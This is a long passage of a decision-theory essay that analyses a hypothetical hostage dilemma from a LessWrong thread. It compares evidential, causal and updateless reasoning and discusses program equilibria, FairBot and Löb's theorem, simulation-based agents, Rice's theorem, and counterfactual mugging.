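One in five may sound easy for two people who learned decision theory from the same forum, but it is a lot to expect of a stranger. Strangers can act alike without deciding in the same way, and only deciding in the same way counts towards *s*. If you and the counterpart were each brought up never to mistreat a captive, you will almost certainly both be kind, but each of you would have been kind whatever the other was like, so this counts towards *k*. Some people also do the opposite of what you do, such as someone who takes advantage of people he thinks are soft and behaves well towards people he thinks are hard. If the chance of meeting one is *t*, the difference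 shrinks to *s* − *t*. If the counterpart has a 25 percent chance of deciding as you do and a 10 percent chance of doing the reverse, the difference is 0.15, which is below one in five, so a follower of EDT exploits.

The agents' situations differ as well. Your hostage may be charming and his tiresome, or he may be short of food. wedrifid specified that the counterpart follows updateless decision theory, which narrows down how he might be deciding, but didn't say that you follow it. If you decide in some other way, his theory doesn't make him your replica, and any link between your choice and his has to come from his having predicted you.

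### What the counterpart judged before he left

asr doubted that a choice made after the separation is useful evidence about a judgement made before it. The judgement that matters here is the counterpart's. He formed a view of you before he left, he will act on that view, and nothing you do later can change it. In terms of the threshold, asr's claim is that *a* and *b* are nearly equal.

The natural reply is that your choice, even years later, can be evidence of how the counterpart judged you, if he judged you by your disposition and you now act on that same disposition. Similarly, a doctor who diagnoses a disease from today's symptoms can learn something about what last year's blood test showed.

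How much you learn depends on two things. Let *j* be the chance that he judged your disposition correctly, and *d* the chance that you act in keeping with the disposition you had when he left. Assume that he is kind exactly when he judged you to be kind, and that before you choose you think it equally likely that your disposition then was kind or exploitative. If you are kind now, the chance that your disposition was kind is *d*. So *a* = *dj* + (1 − *d*)(1 − *j*). If you exploit, the chance is 1 − *d*, which gives *b* = (1 − *d*)*j* + *d*(1 − *j*). Subtracting:

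*a* − *b* = (2*j* − 1)(2*d* − 1)

With an excellent judge and a steady character, both figures are 0.9 and the difference is 0.64, well above 0.2. But if years alone with the hostage have changed you so much that *d* is only 0.6, the difference falls to 0.16, and a follower of EDT exploits. The difference is also 0.16 when both figures are 0.7. Because the two factors multiply, a moderately good judge and a moderately stable character aren't enough, and asr's doubt about decisions made long after the separation is reasonable.

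His objection gets stronger if you know yourself. It would be strange for an adult to put even odds on their own character. Suppose instead that you are 99 percent sure you had a kind disposition when the counterpart left, with *j* and *d* both back at 0.9. If you exploited the hostage now, the most likely explanation would be a lapse, and you would still be about 92 percent sure that your disposition had been kind. The difference between *a* and *b* falls to less than 0.07. So on EDT, the surer you are that you are kind, the less reason you have to spare the hostage. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning the tickle defence, after the example of a gene that makes people smoke by giving them an urge, or tickle. Someone who already feels the urge learns nothing more about their genes by smoking.

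The tickle defence works only if the counterpart judged something you already know about yourself. But he may have predicted how this particular deliberation would end, including what you would make of the tickle defence. You can't find that out by introspection, because you haven't finished deliberating. If he did, your choice is what he was trying to predict, so *d* is 1 and the difference goes back up to 2*j* − 1, which is 0.8 for the excellent judge. It stays there however confident you were beforehand, as long as you weren't certain.

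Leslie (1991) describes an experience that would convince someone he was facing such a predictor. He imagines choosing between Newcomb's boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as he could, and finding every time that a Professor Laplace had foreseen his choice. Nobody who had experienced this could maintain that the professor was merely a good judge of his character. wedrifid's agents have no comparable experience. They know enough about each other to make predictions, but that could also describe two old friends, and old friends are often wrong about what the other would do in a situation new to both.

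A causalist such as Lewis can grant that *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.1, and that sparing the hostage would be excellent news about your loved one. He denies that this is a reason to spare the hostage, because the counterpart formed his judgement before he left. Your choice will not improve your loved one's treatment, just as leaving a letter from the hospital unopened will not keep you well.

Followers of FDT agree with the causalist about the letter and the blood test. They disagree when the counterpart made his prediction by working through your reasoning, because they think the conclusion you reach is then also the one he reached on your behalf. More facts about the counterpart could settle asr's doubt, and a record like Professor Laplace's would settle it completely. But they won't settle the disagreement with the causalist, since Lewis would take the thousand even after seeing that record.

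## Whether a counterpart who predicts you is possible

asr's doubt that the counterpart could exist rested on Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation. An agent who follows updateless decision theory (UDT) needs a prediction of what the other agent will do, he said, and the theorem implies that in general no computation can supply one.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice's theorem builds on Alan Turing's proof about the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will finish on a given input or run forever. Turing showed that no single program can do this correctly for every program and input.

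Rice's theorem extends this to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends on what a program does rather than how it is written. For any such property, including kindness to the hostage, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it.

To see why, suppose a program could read any agent's code and always predict correctly whether that agent will be kind. You could use it to solve the halting problem.

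1. Take any program *M* and any input *x*, where you want to know whether *M* finishes on *x*.
2. Write an agent with these instructions: run *M* on *x*, throw away the result, then be kind to the hostage.
3. If *M* finishes, this agent is kind. If *M* runs forever, he never gets round to the hostage, so he isn't.
4. Ask the predictor whether the agent is kind. The answer tells you whether *M* finishes.

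Turing showed that nothing can do this for every *M* and *x*, so the perfect predictor can't exist. The same proof works for any property that a never-ending program lacks and some other program has, if you replace "be kind to the hostage" with that other program's behaviour. If a never-ending program has the property, the proof works for the opposite property instead.

The agent in step 2 is unusual because it may run forever on a calculation unrelated to the hostage. The proof needs such an agent because the theorem is about a method that is right about every program, whereas wedrifid's counterpart only has to be right about you.

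For any particular agent, a correct predictor trivially exists. You will either be kind or not, so one of two very short programs, one that prints "kind" and one that prints "not kind", predicts you correctly. The counterpart still needs evidence about you to know which one. This is the ordinary difficulty of getting to know someone and doesn't come from Rice's theorem.

A deadline also removes the obstacle, and you have one because you must decide what to do with the hostage while the hostage is alive. Suppose anyone who hasn't chosen kindness within a million steps of computation counts as exploiting. A counterpart with your code could run a copy of you for a million steps and check whether it chose kindness. This might be slow, but it always ends and gives the right answer for every agent with that deadline.

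A predictor can also give up on hard cases. Rice's theorem allows a method that is never wrong when it answers, as long as it sometimes answers "can't tell". *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses this approach to design agents that read each other's code. Ideally, an agent would detect whether another program's output depends on certain private random numbers, but this is undecidable by Rice's theorem. The agent instead checks whether the program reads those numbers at all. This check sometimes flags a program that reads the numbers and ignores them, but it never misses one that uses them. A counterpart could likewise be kind only when a test he can complete shows that you will be kind. He would wrong some kind people but never mistake an exploiter for a kind person.

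The LessWrong post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* makes asr's objection to agents who read each other's source code. It correctly describes the theorem as a limit on reliably analysing arbitrary programs. But the hostage case doesn't require analysing arbitrary programs or predicting with perfect reliability. With the illustrative payoffs, a little over 60 percent accuracy is enough.

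### The suspicion about AIXI

wedrifid answered asr by asking whether he was confusing UDT with AIXI, a theoretical agent defined by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI considers every computable way the world might work, gives the simpler ones more weight, and picks the act with the best expected result over all of them. No computer can run it, because it would have to find out which of infinitely many programs would produce the observations it has made so far, and some of those programs never finish.

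UDT is a rule for choosing, given whatever beliefs one starts with. An agent can follow it with rough guesses about a few possibilities, without beliefs about every computable world, so the counterpart doesn't have to be AIXI. If he did, asr would be right that he couldn't exist. Confusing the two would have been understandable, since people on the forum often discussed UDT together with starting beliefs as broad as AIXI's.

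asr doesn't seem to have made the mistake wedrifid suspected, though. He explained that he objected because UDT requires one agent to predict another. I think wedrifid was still right that the difficult part is making the predictions.

### Two agents who predict each other

In the hostage case, you and the counterpart are each trying to predict the other. Suppose each of you uses the obvious method, which is to run a copy of the other and do whatever the copy does. Your copy of the counterpart starts by running a copy of you, which starts by running a copy of him, and so on forever, so neither of you ever decides. If you both exploit when time runs out, a deadline doesn't help, because it will pass before either copy decides and you will both exploit.

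Agents can avoid the regress by comparing code instead of running it. Suppose an agent is kind if and only if the other's code is identical to his own. Two such agents are kind to each other, and neither could do better by switching to a different program. Moshe Tennenholtz, who studied such agents in 2004, called this a program equilibrium. But it is fragile. Critch (2016) pointed out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that adding an irrelevant comment to one agent's code, or writing one agent in C++ and the other in Python, is enough to make the two exploit each other. Because the method requires identical code, it doesn't help two people who merely know each other well.

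### Being kind if you can prove that he is

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied an agent called FairBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. FairBot reads the other agent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the other agent will be kind to it. If it finds one, it is kind, and otherwise it exploits the other agent. This makes FairBot conditionally kind, meaning that it is kind if and only if it predicts that the other agent will be. As long as its axioms prove only true things, no agent can take advantage of it.

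When two FairBots meet, both are kind, even though each needs a proof that the other will be kind and neither seems able to go first. This follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two agents would do, and all of them got it wrong at first. They typically answered that both proof searches would run to their limit and both agents would exploit.

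For a system of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic, let □*p* mean "the system has a proof of *p*". We can write □*p* as a statement of arithmetic by encoding proofs as numbers. According to Löb's theorem, if the system proves "if □*p*, then *p*", it also proves *p*. So the system can prove "if □*p*, then *p*" only for statements that it can prove anyway. This is surprising, because it seems harmless to assume that a statement is true if the system can prove it.

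Suppose you and the counterpart are both FairBots. Let *A* be the statement that you are kind and *B* the statement that the counterpart is kind.

1. You are kind if there is a proof that he is, so if □*B*, then *A*. In the same way, if □*A*, then *B*. Both facts follow directly from the two agents' code, so the system can prove them.
2. Therefore, if □*A* and □*B*, then *A* and *B*.
3. Anyone who has a proof of "*A* and *B*" can get a proof of each half from it. So if □(*A* and *B*), then □*A* and □*B*.
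4. Putting steps 2 and 3 together, if □(*A* and *B*), then *A* and *B*.
5. The system has now proved "if □*p*, then *p*", where *p* is "*A* and *B*". By Löb's theorem, it also proves "*A* and *B*".

So there is a proof that both of you are kind. Each of you finds it, and each of you is kind.

Löb's theorem has a short proof. Gödel's method of self-reference lets us construct a sentence *S* that is equivalent to "if *S* is provable, then *p*". Suppose *S* is provable. Then the system can also prove that *S* is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical, and combining that with *S* gives a proof of *p*. So if *S* is provable, *p* is provable. We were given that if *p* is provable, then *p*. Therefore, if *S* is provable, then *p*, which is equivalent to *S*. This proves *S*, so *S* is provable, and *p* follows. The proof doesn't require running a copy of a copy, which is how the FairBots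 avoid the regress.

The outcome depends on what each agent needs a proof of. Two agents who are each kind unless they can prove that the other will exploit them end up exploiting each other, even though their rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. The five steps show this if you replace "is kind" with "exploits" throughout. In the mixed case, an agent who needs proof of kindness meets one who needs proof of exploitation. This was an open problem for agents with limited time until Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved it in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also checked their results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

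The FairBots of Barasz and colleagues can search through infinitely many proofs, which no real agent can do. Critch limited his agents to proofs of at most *k* characters. If *k* is too small for any useful proof, both agents exploit. To show that they are kind when *k* is large, he proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Suppose the system proves, for every *k*, that if *p*(*k*) has a proof of at most *f*(*k*) characters, then *p*(*k*) is true. Then, in a well-designed proof system, *p*(*k*) is true for every *k* above some threshold, as long as *f*(*k*) grows faster than the logarithm of *k*. The logarithm appears because the proof of mutual kindness is a fixed text with the number *k* written into it, and the length of a written number grows only with its logarithm, so a search limit of *k* characters eventually exceeds the length of the proof.

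Critch's agents don't need to run the same program or have the same limit. Barasz and colleagues showed that they don't even need the same axioms, as long as their axioms overlap enough for both to follow the proof.

Critch also imagined two FairBots in separate rooms who print their answers at the same moment, so that neither answer can affect the other. The hostage case can work the same way. The two agents have to read each other's code before they lose contact, but they can look for the proof years later. A FairBot counterpart is kind to you only if he has proved that you will be kind, so you can't end up exploiting his kindness, however attractive the 11 units are. Critch took this as a challenge to causal decision theory, but a causalist can accept the result and still reject the premise about keeping to a policy.

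### Being kind with probability *e* and otherwise copying him

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2019) gives a simpler way to avoid the regress. With some small probability *e*, its agent is kind unconditionally. Otherwise, it runs a copy of the other agent to see how that agent would treat it, and does the same.

If both agents follow this rule, each copy also has probability *e* of being kind outright, which ends the chain. The chance that the chain continues past *n* decisions is (1 − *e*)^*n*, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. It takes 1/*e* decisions on average. If *e* is 5 percent, the average is 20, and the chance of needing more than 100 is about 0.6 percent. The last decision in the chain is always kind, and each earlier agent copies the one below it, so both real agents are kind every time.

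Oesterheld compared this agent to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated prisoner's dilemmas that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. The hostage case has no earlier rounds to copy, so the agent simulates them.

If an agent is sometimes kind without checking, you do better by always exploiting him than by always being kind only if he skips the check more than 80 percent of the time. Say he doesn't run the copy with probability *e*. If you always exploit, he is kind to your loved one only when he doesn't run it, so you can expect 10*e* + 1. If you are always kind, so is he, and you get 9. When *e* is 5 percent, exploiting gets you 1.5.

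You can't improve on this by being kind only some of the time. If you are kind with probability *q*, then he is kind with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*q*, and your expected payoff is

10*e* + 1 + (8 − 10*e*)*q*

which goes up with *q* whenever *e* is less than 0.8. The agent does lose a little when he meets a determined exploiter. He can then expect 1 − 2*e*, or 0.9 when *e* is 5 percent, where a FairBot would get 1.

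These calculations depend on your copy doing what you would do. If you could tell whether you were the copy, you might treat the simulated hostage kindly and exploit the real one. Cooper and colleagues designed a version in which the simulated programs can't tell they are simulated. That is much harder to arrange for a person, who might notice that the ship was fake.

The method also takes longer the smaller *e* is. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* fits the agent into a few lines of code but notes that it may run for a very long time. The method also suits only two players. With three, an agent who simulates both of the others whenever he isn't kind outright starts 2 − 2*e* new simulations on average. If *e* is below one half, that is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end. Cooper and colleagues solved this problem by giving all the players access to the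 same random numbers, which settle beforehand how deep the simulations go.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) sketches proofs that a proof-seeker and a simulator are also kind to each other. The basic reason is that the simulator is certain to be kind to anyone who is certain to be kind to him. So if there is a proof that the proof-seeker is kind, there is also a proof that the simulator is, and then the proof-seeker is kind. This has the form "if *p* is provable, then *p*", so Löb's theorem implies that the proof-seeker is kind, and therefore that the simulator is too. The note's one exception is a variant of PrudentBot, an agent who is stricter than FairBot.

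Being able to predict each other doesn't guarantee a fair outcome. Tennenholtz proved that agents who read each other's code can sustain any achievable pair of payoffs in which each gets at least what he could secure alone. In the hostage case, exploiting guarantees you a payoff of 1. Suppose the counterpart's rule is to be kind 30 percent of the time if you are always kind, and never otherwise. You can expect 2 if you are kind and 1 if you exploit, so you do better by being kind. He can then expect 10.4 while mistreating your loved one 70 percent of the time. If your own rule is just as demanding, you could easily end up exploiting each other.

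### When the slower agent predicts the faster one

A counterpart who predicts you by running a copy needs at least as much computing power as you have, and usually more. But he can often predict you without a copy, just as you can know that the product of two enormous even numbers is even without multiplying them. In Critch's theorem, the agents' limits can differ by any amount, provided that both are above the threshold and each agent searches a little further when the other's code is longer. An agent that searches only fairly short proofs can then predict one that searches proofs a trillion times as long, because there is a short proof of what the other will do.

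Being much faster than the counterpart can hurt you. LessWrong users call this the "agent simulates predictor" problem and usually discuss it as a version of Newcomb's problem. In the hostage case, suppose you are fast enough to run a copy of the counterpart from start to finish, while he is far too slow to do the same to you. Whatever the copy does, exploiting gets you 2 more, so you exploit. He can work this out in a minute without simulating you, so he exploits too, and you get 1 each.

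If neither of you had been able to look, you might each have got 9. Followers of causal decision theory would have exploited anyway. Followers of evidential decision theory might have been kind before looking, but not afterwards, just as they take both of Newcomb's boxes when both are transparent. To do better, you would have to decide before you look and then stick to your decision.

For any given predictor, some agents are too hard to predict. Barasz and colleagues describe a series of increasingly cautious FairBots, each of which needs stronger assumptions than the last before it is kind. They study agents that decide by looking for proofs about what the other would do. Any agent of this type that exploits those who always exploit will fail to reach mutual kindness with every FairBot beyond some point in the series. There is also no agent that does best against everybody, because another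 agent can always be kind to everyone except that one. A suitable counterpart can therefore exist for you without being suitable for everyone.

### Wolpert's limits on inference

In 2008 the physicist David Wolpert proved limits on prediction that apply even to agents with unlimited computing power. He defined an inference device as anything with a setup that can take at least two values and an output that can be yes or no. Both depend on the state of the whole universe. The setup determines, among other things, which question the device is answering. The device infers a quantity if, for every value the quantity can have, some setup guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does it have this value?"

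Wolpert proved that for every device there is something it can't infer. For example, a device can't infer its own output, because if it is asked whether that output is "no", both "yes" and "no" are wrong.

He also proved that two devices can't both infer each other's outputs if their setups are independent, meaning that any setup of one can occur together with any setup of the other. If they could, your device would have a setup that correctly answers "Is the counterpart's output no?", which makes your output the opposite of his. His device would have a setup that correctly answers "Is your output yes?", which makes his output the same as yours. Independence allows both setups at once, and then the two outputs would have to be both the same and different.

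This doesn't rule out the hostage case, because the two agents there don't need to answer every question about each other. Each only needs to predict whether the other will be kind, and a conditionally kind agent is kind when he predicts that the other will be. Their choices then only have to match, and two people can both be kind without contradiction. But two agents can't both predict correctly if one does what he expects the other to do and the other does the opposite of what he expects, like someone who takes advantage of people he thinks are soft.

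Wolpert's theorem also allows one device to infer the other, so the counterpart could predict you perfectly if you can't predict him perfectly. The theorem only rules out both predictors being guaranteed correct, so it doesn't prevent two agents from each being right about the other 70 or even 90 percent of the time.

### What a human would need

Technically Exists' *Cooperation in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma* notes that proof-based agents can reason properly about other agents only if they can access those agents' code and prove things about it, and real people don't have source code. Barasz and colleagues said that people's ability to read each other bears "only the slightest analogy" to their set-up. They claimed to have shown that this kind of cooperation is possible, but not that it is practical.

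For a human to be a fit partner for the counterpart, the human would have to be conditionally kind, and the counterpart would have to be able to tell.

The need for the condition is a little uncomfortable. Suppose the counterpart is sure that you will be kind whatever he does. Exploiting then gets him 2 more, so a follower of UDT who cares only about the payoffs has reason to exploit. Here is what a counterpart who reasons this way would do if he could read you perfectly:

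| Your disposition | What he does | What you get |
|---|---|---|
| Kind whatever he does | Exploits | −1 |
| Exploit whatever he does | Exploits | 1 |
| Kind if and only if he is | Is kind | 9 |

PrudentBot follows this pattern. FairBot doesn't, because it cooperates with anyone who will provably cooperate with it, including those who would have cooperated anyway. Barasz and colleagues considered this a fault and defended their view with an example. If you have a cold, you could stay at home to protect your friends. The virus could mutate and put you in hospital, with a small chance of causing a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, you are in a prisoner's dilemma with an opponent that always cooperates, and nobody thinks you should cooperate in return by going out and infecting people.

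The example shows that the table alone gives you no reason to reward unconditional kindness, but it is less persuasive about a hostage, who is a person and can suffer. As Barasz and colleagues acknowledged, someone who cared enough about the welfare of viruses would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma with them.

To tell conditional from unconditional kindness, the counterpart has to know more than how you will treat him. Barasz and colleagues proved that if an agent of their type looks only at how the other will treat it, and is provably kind to FairBot, it must also be kind to agents that are kind unconditionally, because it can't tell the two apart when both will provably be kind to it. PrudentBot therefore also checks how the other would treat an agent that always exploits. In human terms, the counterpart would need good reason to believe that you would put his loved one to work if you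 thought he was mistreating yours, and many decent people couldn't convince him of that because it wouldn't be true.

A player can be more or less readable, and Duclaux and colleagues studied the cases between the extremes. Each program in their model receives a precise or vague belief about which program the other might be, instead of reading its code. Beliefs that carry no information leave the players in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, while beliefs that identify the other program exactly are as good as having its code. In experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that could last in equilibrium and the amount that emerged when more successful programs became more common over time.

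This is much closer to wedrifid's story than reading code is. But Duclaux and colleagues assumed that both players know the full list of programs the other might be running, and nobody has such a list for human characters. Language models may come closer to meeting that assumption, since they can write programs to play for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), the best models scored above 85 percent on a test of reasoning about the code for such games.

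A human counterpart could make many mistakes and still predict you well enough for conditional kindness to be worthwhile. Suppose two conditionally kind people each recognise the other as conditionally kind 70 percent of the time, independently, and exploit the other when they fail to. They will both be kind only 49 percent of the time, but each can expect 6.6, compared with 1 for two people who always exploit. Someone who pretended to be conditionally kind and then exploited would do better only if they fooled the other person more than 56 percent of the time.

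## What updateless reasoning recommends

The fourth premise of the argument for kindness is that you should keep to the policy you would have chosen before the separation. Updateless decision theory (UDT), which wedrifid's counterpart follows, makes this a general rule for decisions. How much the rule matters in the hostage case depends on what you have learned by the time you choose.

### How an updateless agent chooses

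Wei Dai set out the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), before it had its present name. He treated the agent as a program, *S*, that takes an input *X*, containing all the agent's memories and perceptions, and returns an output *Y*. The world is a larger program that runs *S*, so the agent can compare two outputs by working out how the larger program would continue after each. As with the two calculators, any program that always gives the same answers as *S* will return whatever *S* returns, and the counterpart may be using such a program to predict you.

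The agent may not know which program is the world, so he considers a list of candidates. McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), wrote Dai's rule as a formula. For each possible output *Y*, the agent calculates

EU(*Y*) = Σ *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

and returns the output with the highest total. The symbols mean:

- *E* is one complete way for things to go, written as a list with a full history for each candidate program.
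- *M*(*X*, *Y*, *E*) is the probability that the programs would produce those histories if the agent returned *Y* on receiving *X*. Dai called the source of these probabilities a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it would work.
- *U*(*E*) is how much the agent values that list of histories. If he thinks one candidate likelier than another to be the world, he gives its history more weight here. These weights are his starting beliefs.
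- Σ means that he adds up the products for every possible *E*.
- EU(*Y*) is the total, the expected utility of returning *Y*.

In Dai's formula, the agent uses *X* only to find which parts of the world depend on his output. He does not first rule out the candidates that conflict with *X* and raise the probabilities of the rest, as a follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would.

An updateless agent rarely chooses differently from one who updates. They disagree only when something in a history where the agent doesn't receive *X* depends on what he would have done if he had. Otherwise, such histories add the same amount to the total for every output, and he can ignore them. Dai gave the example of an urn with five red and five white balls, drawn without replacement. The agent states the probability that the next ball is red and earns points for accuracy. An updateless agent starts at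 1/2 and gives 4/9 after seeing a red ball, as an updating agent would.

Dai soon found a fault in this first version, now called UDT1. In a passage quoted in the discussion of *UDT1.01* (2024), he explained that he had assumed an agent who picked the best output for each input would get the best overall strategy, but had then found an apparent counterexample. In it, someone makes two copies of you, gives one a card marked 1 and the other a card marked 2, and pays them only if they press different buttons. Under UDT1, the copy with card 1 considers what would happen if he pressed the left button on seeing card 1, but he can't work out from this what the copy with card 2 will do. If he supposes that they will reason alike, and both press left, they get nothing.

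In the corrected version, UDT1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy *f*, which assigns an output to every input he might receive:

EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) × *U*(*E*)

Here *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability of the histories in *E* if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the best policy without using his input *X*, and only then looks up the output that policy assigns to *X*. With two cards and two buttons, there are four policies, two of which win. Identical copies will settle on the same winning policy.

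### When neither of you learns anything

In wedrifid's story, neither agent learns what the other does. If your counterpart matches your choice 90 percent of the time, the kind policy is worth 8 and the exploiting policy 2 under both updateless reasoning and EDT. A follower of EDT has learned that he holds a hostage and that his counterpart has gone, but he would have learned this whatever the counterpart decided, so updating on it makes no difference on your side of the story. Both theories recommend kindness because of the dependence between the two choices.

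The exception is the follower of EDT who exploits because of the tickle defence, since he is already sure of his kind disposition. If he reasoned from beliefs he might have held before he knew his character, the link would be strong enough again.

Updatelessness may also matter on the counterpart's side. If he calculates before choosing that you will be kind, he might treat this as settled and exploit your loved one. wedrifid stipulated that he follows UDT, so he would not reason this way, or at least not if he could ignore his calculations as well as his observations.

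### When you hear that he has been kind

Now suppose only the counterpart accelerates, so that he can send you news but you can't affect him. A message arrives that proves he has been kind to your loved one and will go on being kind for the rest of her life. You get 11 if you exploit the hostage and 9 if you are kind. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends exploiting, as it always does. Evidential decision theory (EDT) now recommends it too, because your choice is no longer evidence about how your loved one is treated.

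An updateless agent compares policies that cover both hearing that the counterpart was kind and hearing that he was exploitative. Suppose the counterpart is kind if he predicts that you would be kind if you learned he had been kind, and exploits you otherwise. He predicts correctly 90 percent of the time.

| If you hear he was kind | If you hear he exploited | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Kind | Exploit | 8.2 |
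| Kind | Kind | 8.0 |
| Exploit | Exploit | 2.0 |
| Exploit | Kind | 0.2 |

The best policy is to answer kindness with kindness and exploitation with exploitation. An agent who follows it gives up 2 when the good news comes, but he hears good news nine times in ten, while agents who would exploit on hearing it hear it only one time in ten. The policy beats constant exploitation when the counterpart predicts correctly more than about 56 percent of the time. Unconditional kindness requires 60 percent, because the agent loses more when the counterpart wrongly takes him for an exploiter.

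Parfit's hitchhiker is a similar puzzle. A driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to safety only if he predicts that you will pay him $10,000 when you get there. Once you are safe, paying gains you nothing. *UDT1.01* classes this as a "retrocausal" effect, meaning that something in your past depended on a prediction of what you would do later, although nothing travels backwards in time. Whether or not one accepts the reasoning, the benefit is real, because the hitchhiker who pays is alive and, in this version of the hostage case, your loved one is safe.

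### When a coin made you the holder

In the third version there is only one hostage. A fair coin decides whether the counterpart takes your loved one away (heads) or you take his (tails). He would be kind on heads if and only if he predicted that you would be kind on tails. We assume for now that he predicts perfectly. The coin lands tails, so your loved one stays safely at home. You and the counterpart fly apart, and you have to decide what to do with the person on your ship.

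Before the toss, the two policies are worth:

- kindness: ½ × (−1) + ½ × 10 = 4.5
- exploitation: ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

Once you know that you are the holder, kindness is worth −1 and exploitation 1, so followers of CDT and EDT both exploit. An updateless agent uses the first pair of figures and is kind. Even if the counterpart's predictions are imperfect, the kind policy is better as long as he is more than 20 percentage points more likely to be kind to someone who would be kind than to someone who would not. The threshold is the same as in the original story because the coin halves both the loss and the gain from being kind.

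The hostage case is the problem Vladimir Nesov posed in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), with a person in place of money. A trustworthy being called Omega, which can predict your decisions, tells you that it has tossed a fair coin. On heads it would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would hand over $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, and Omega asks for the $100. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Nesov ruled out the easy reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, you first heard of the game after the toss and so could not have committed to paying, and the coin lands the same way in nearly every quantum branch, so hardly any other version of you collects the prize. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend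 refusing, and updateless decision theory recommends paying.

Nesov doesn't mention any good that your $100 does, whereas kindness to the hostage gives a real person a better life and gives the counterpart 10. Many people would be kind in the third version for those benefits alone, so we can learn little from their willingness about whether updateless reasoning is right.

To separate the two reasons, we can give the counterpart the opposite rule. Suppose that on heads he would have been kind only if he predicted that you would exploit the hostage on tails. The exploiting policy is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 10 = 5.5 and the kind policy −0.5, so an updateless agent with only these payoffs in view exploits the hostage for the sake of a reward in a history that never happened. UDT therefore recommends sparing the hostage only when the counterpart's rule rewards doing so. A commenter on Nesov's post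 made the same point with a more extreme case, in which Omega might have explained how to build a safe artificial intelligence if the coin had landed heads, but now asks you to murder fifteen people. Another commenter answered that he would do it, "of course", if Omega was trustworthy. A third reply was that anyone who thinks he has received such an offer has more probably gone insane. That is sensible, but it doesn't resolve the case where we stipulate that the offer is genuine.

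### The agent you would choose to be

The simplest argument for paying Omega came from another commenter. If Omega instead told you that you would have received $10,000 had it not predicted that you would refuse to pay on tails, you would wish you had been the sort of person who pays. You should therefore want to be that sort of person before you know how the coin landed. And if you want to be someone who acts a certain way in a situation, you should act that way when the situation arises.

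*UDT1.01* adds a reason based on the design of artificial agents. An agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure and expects to deal with others who predict it will replace any procedure that does badly in those dealings. An engineer might as well start with a procedure the agent would keep.

The first commenter argues from what you would have wanted to be to what you should do now, and critics reject that step. One replied that the coin had already landed, that he had lost, and that paying would not raise his chance of getting $10,000. In the third version of the hostage case, someone who exploits the hostage shows that he was never the sort of person who spares one. That would have been bad for his loved one if the coin had landed heads, but it did not, and she is at home.

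An updateless agent can say that he does better on average, but that average includes the heads history, and the two sides disagree about whether that history should still count. Defenders answer that we are thinking about the problem before we are in it, when both results are still possible. This is a good reason to wish now that you would pay in future, but someone who already holds the hostage and never thought about the matter before needs a different reason.

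People's willingness to repay a friend for a losing lottery ticket has ordinary explanations that don't extend to a counterpart they will never meet again. In one example, a company comes to your house while you are out, selling the last two tickets in a lottery. Each costs $100, and one of them wins $10,000. Your friend Bob buys one for you with his own money, it loses, and he asks for his $100 back. Most people would pay, even though the ticket is now worthless, because it was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But as others on the thread pointed out, you have a long friendship with Bob and want him to do you such favours again. The example also doesn't include the condition that Bob would have kept the winnings from someone who wouldn't have repaid him.

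A better argument, also from LessWrong, uses a case where an agent who disregards the unrealised result of a coin toss ends up worse off whichever way the coin lands. Each agent again holds a hostage, as in the original story, and both see the toss. Whatever the result, an agent's counterpart is kind if and only if he predicts that the agent would have been kind had the coin landed the other way. An agent who gives no weight to the result that didn't happen will exploit on both heads and tails and get 1 either way, while one who is kind on both will get 9.

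This is a strong reason to think in terms of whole policies, but it is not enough for the third version. A follower of EDT who expects to behave the same way on heads as on tails would also be kind, because his kindness on one is evidence of what he would have done on the other. In the third version, the agent who loses the toss and spares the hostage gets −1 when he could have had 1, and he is not compensated for that loss anywhere.

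The appeal to an earlier self is also incomplete, because the earlier self needs some way of deciding too. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* proposed that an artificial agent should do what its creator would have wanted if the creator had had time to write down the best output for every input. Such an agent pays Omega. But the same commenter thought that it could be rational for two people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and that if they built agents to play for them, with neither agent able to see the other's code, those agents should defect too. Another commenter called this approach "pass the buck" decision theory.

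### Schwarz's objection

In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), which is based on his referee's report for a philosophy journal, Wolfgang Schwarz argues bluntly against ignoring what you know. He criticizes functional decision theory (FDT), but the criticism also applies to UDT wherever the two agree. One of his examples is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where you can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other. FDT recommends leaving the thousand, because if it recommended taking both, the predictor would probably have foreseen that and left the first box empty. Schwarz finds this advice insane because the million is already there and nothing you do will remove it.

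In the second version of the hostage case, your loved one's good treatment is as settled as the million. Schwarz thinks it makes no sense to spare the hostage to secure that treatment, though you might have other reasons to spare him. He admits that neither side of the debate can prove its judgement correct from neutral premises.

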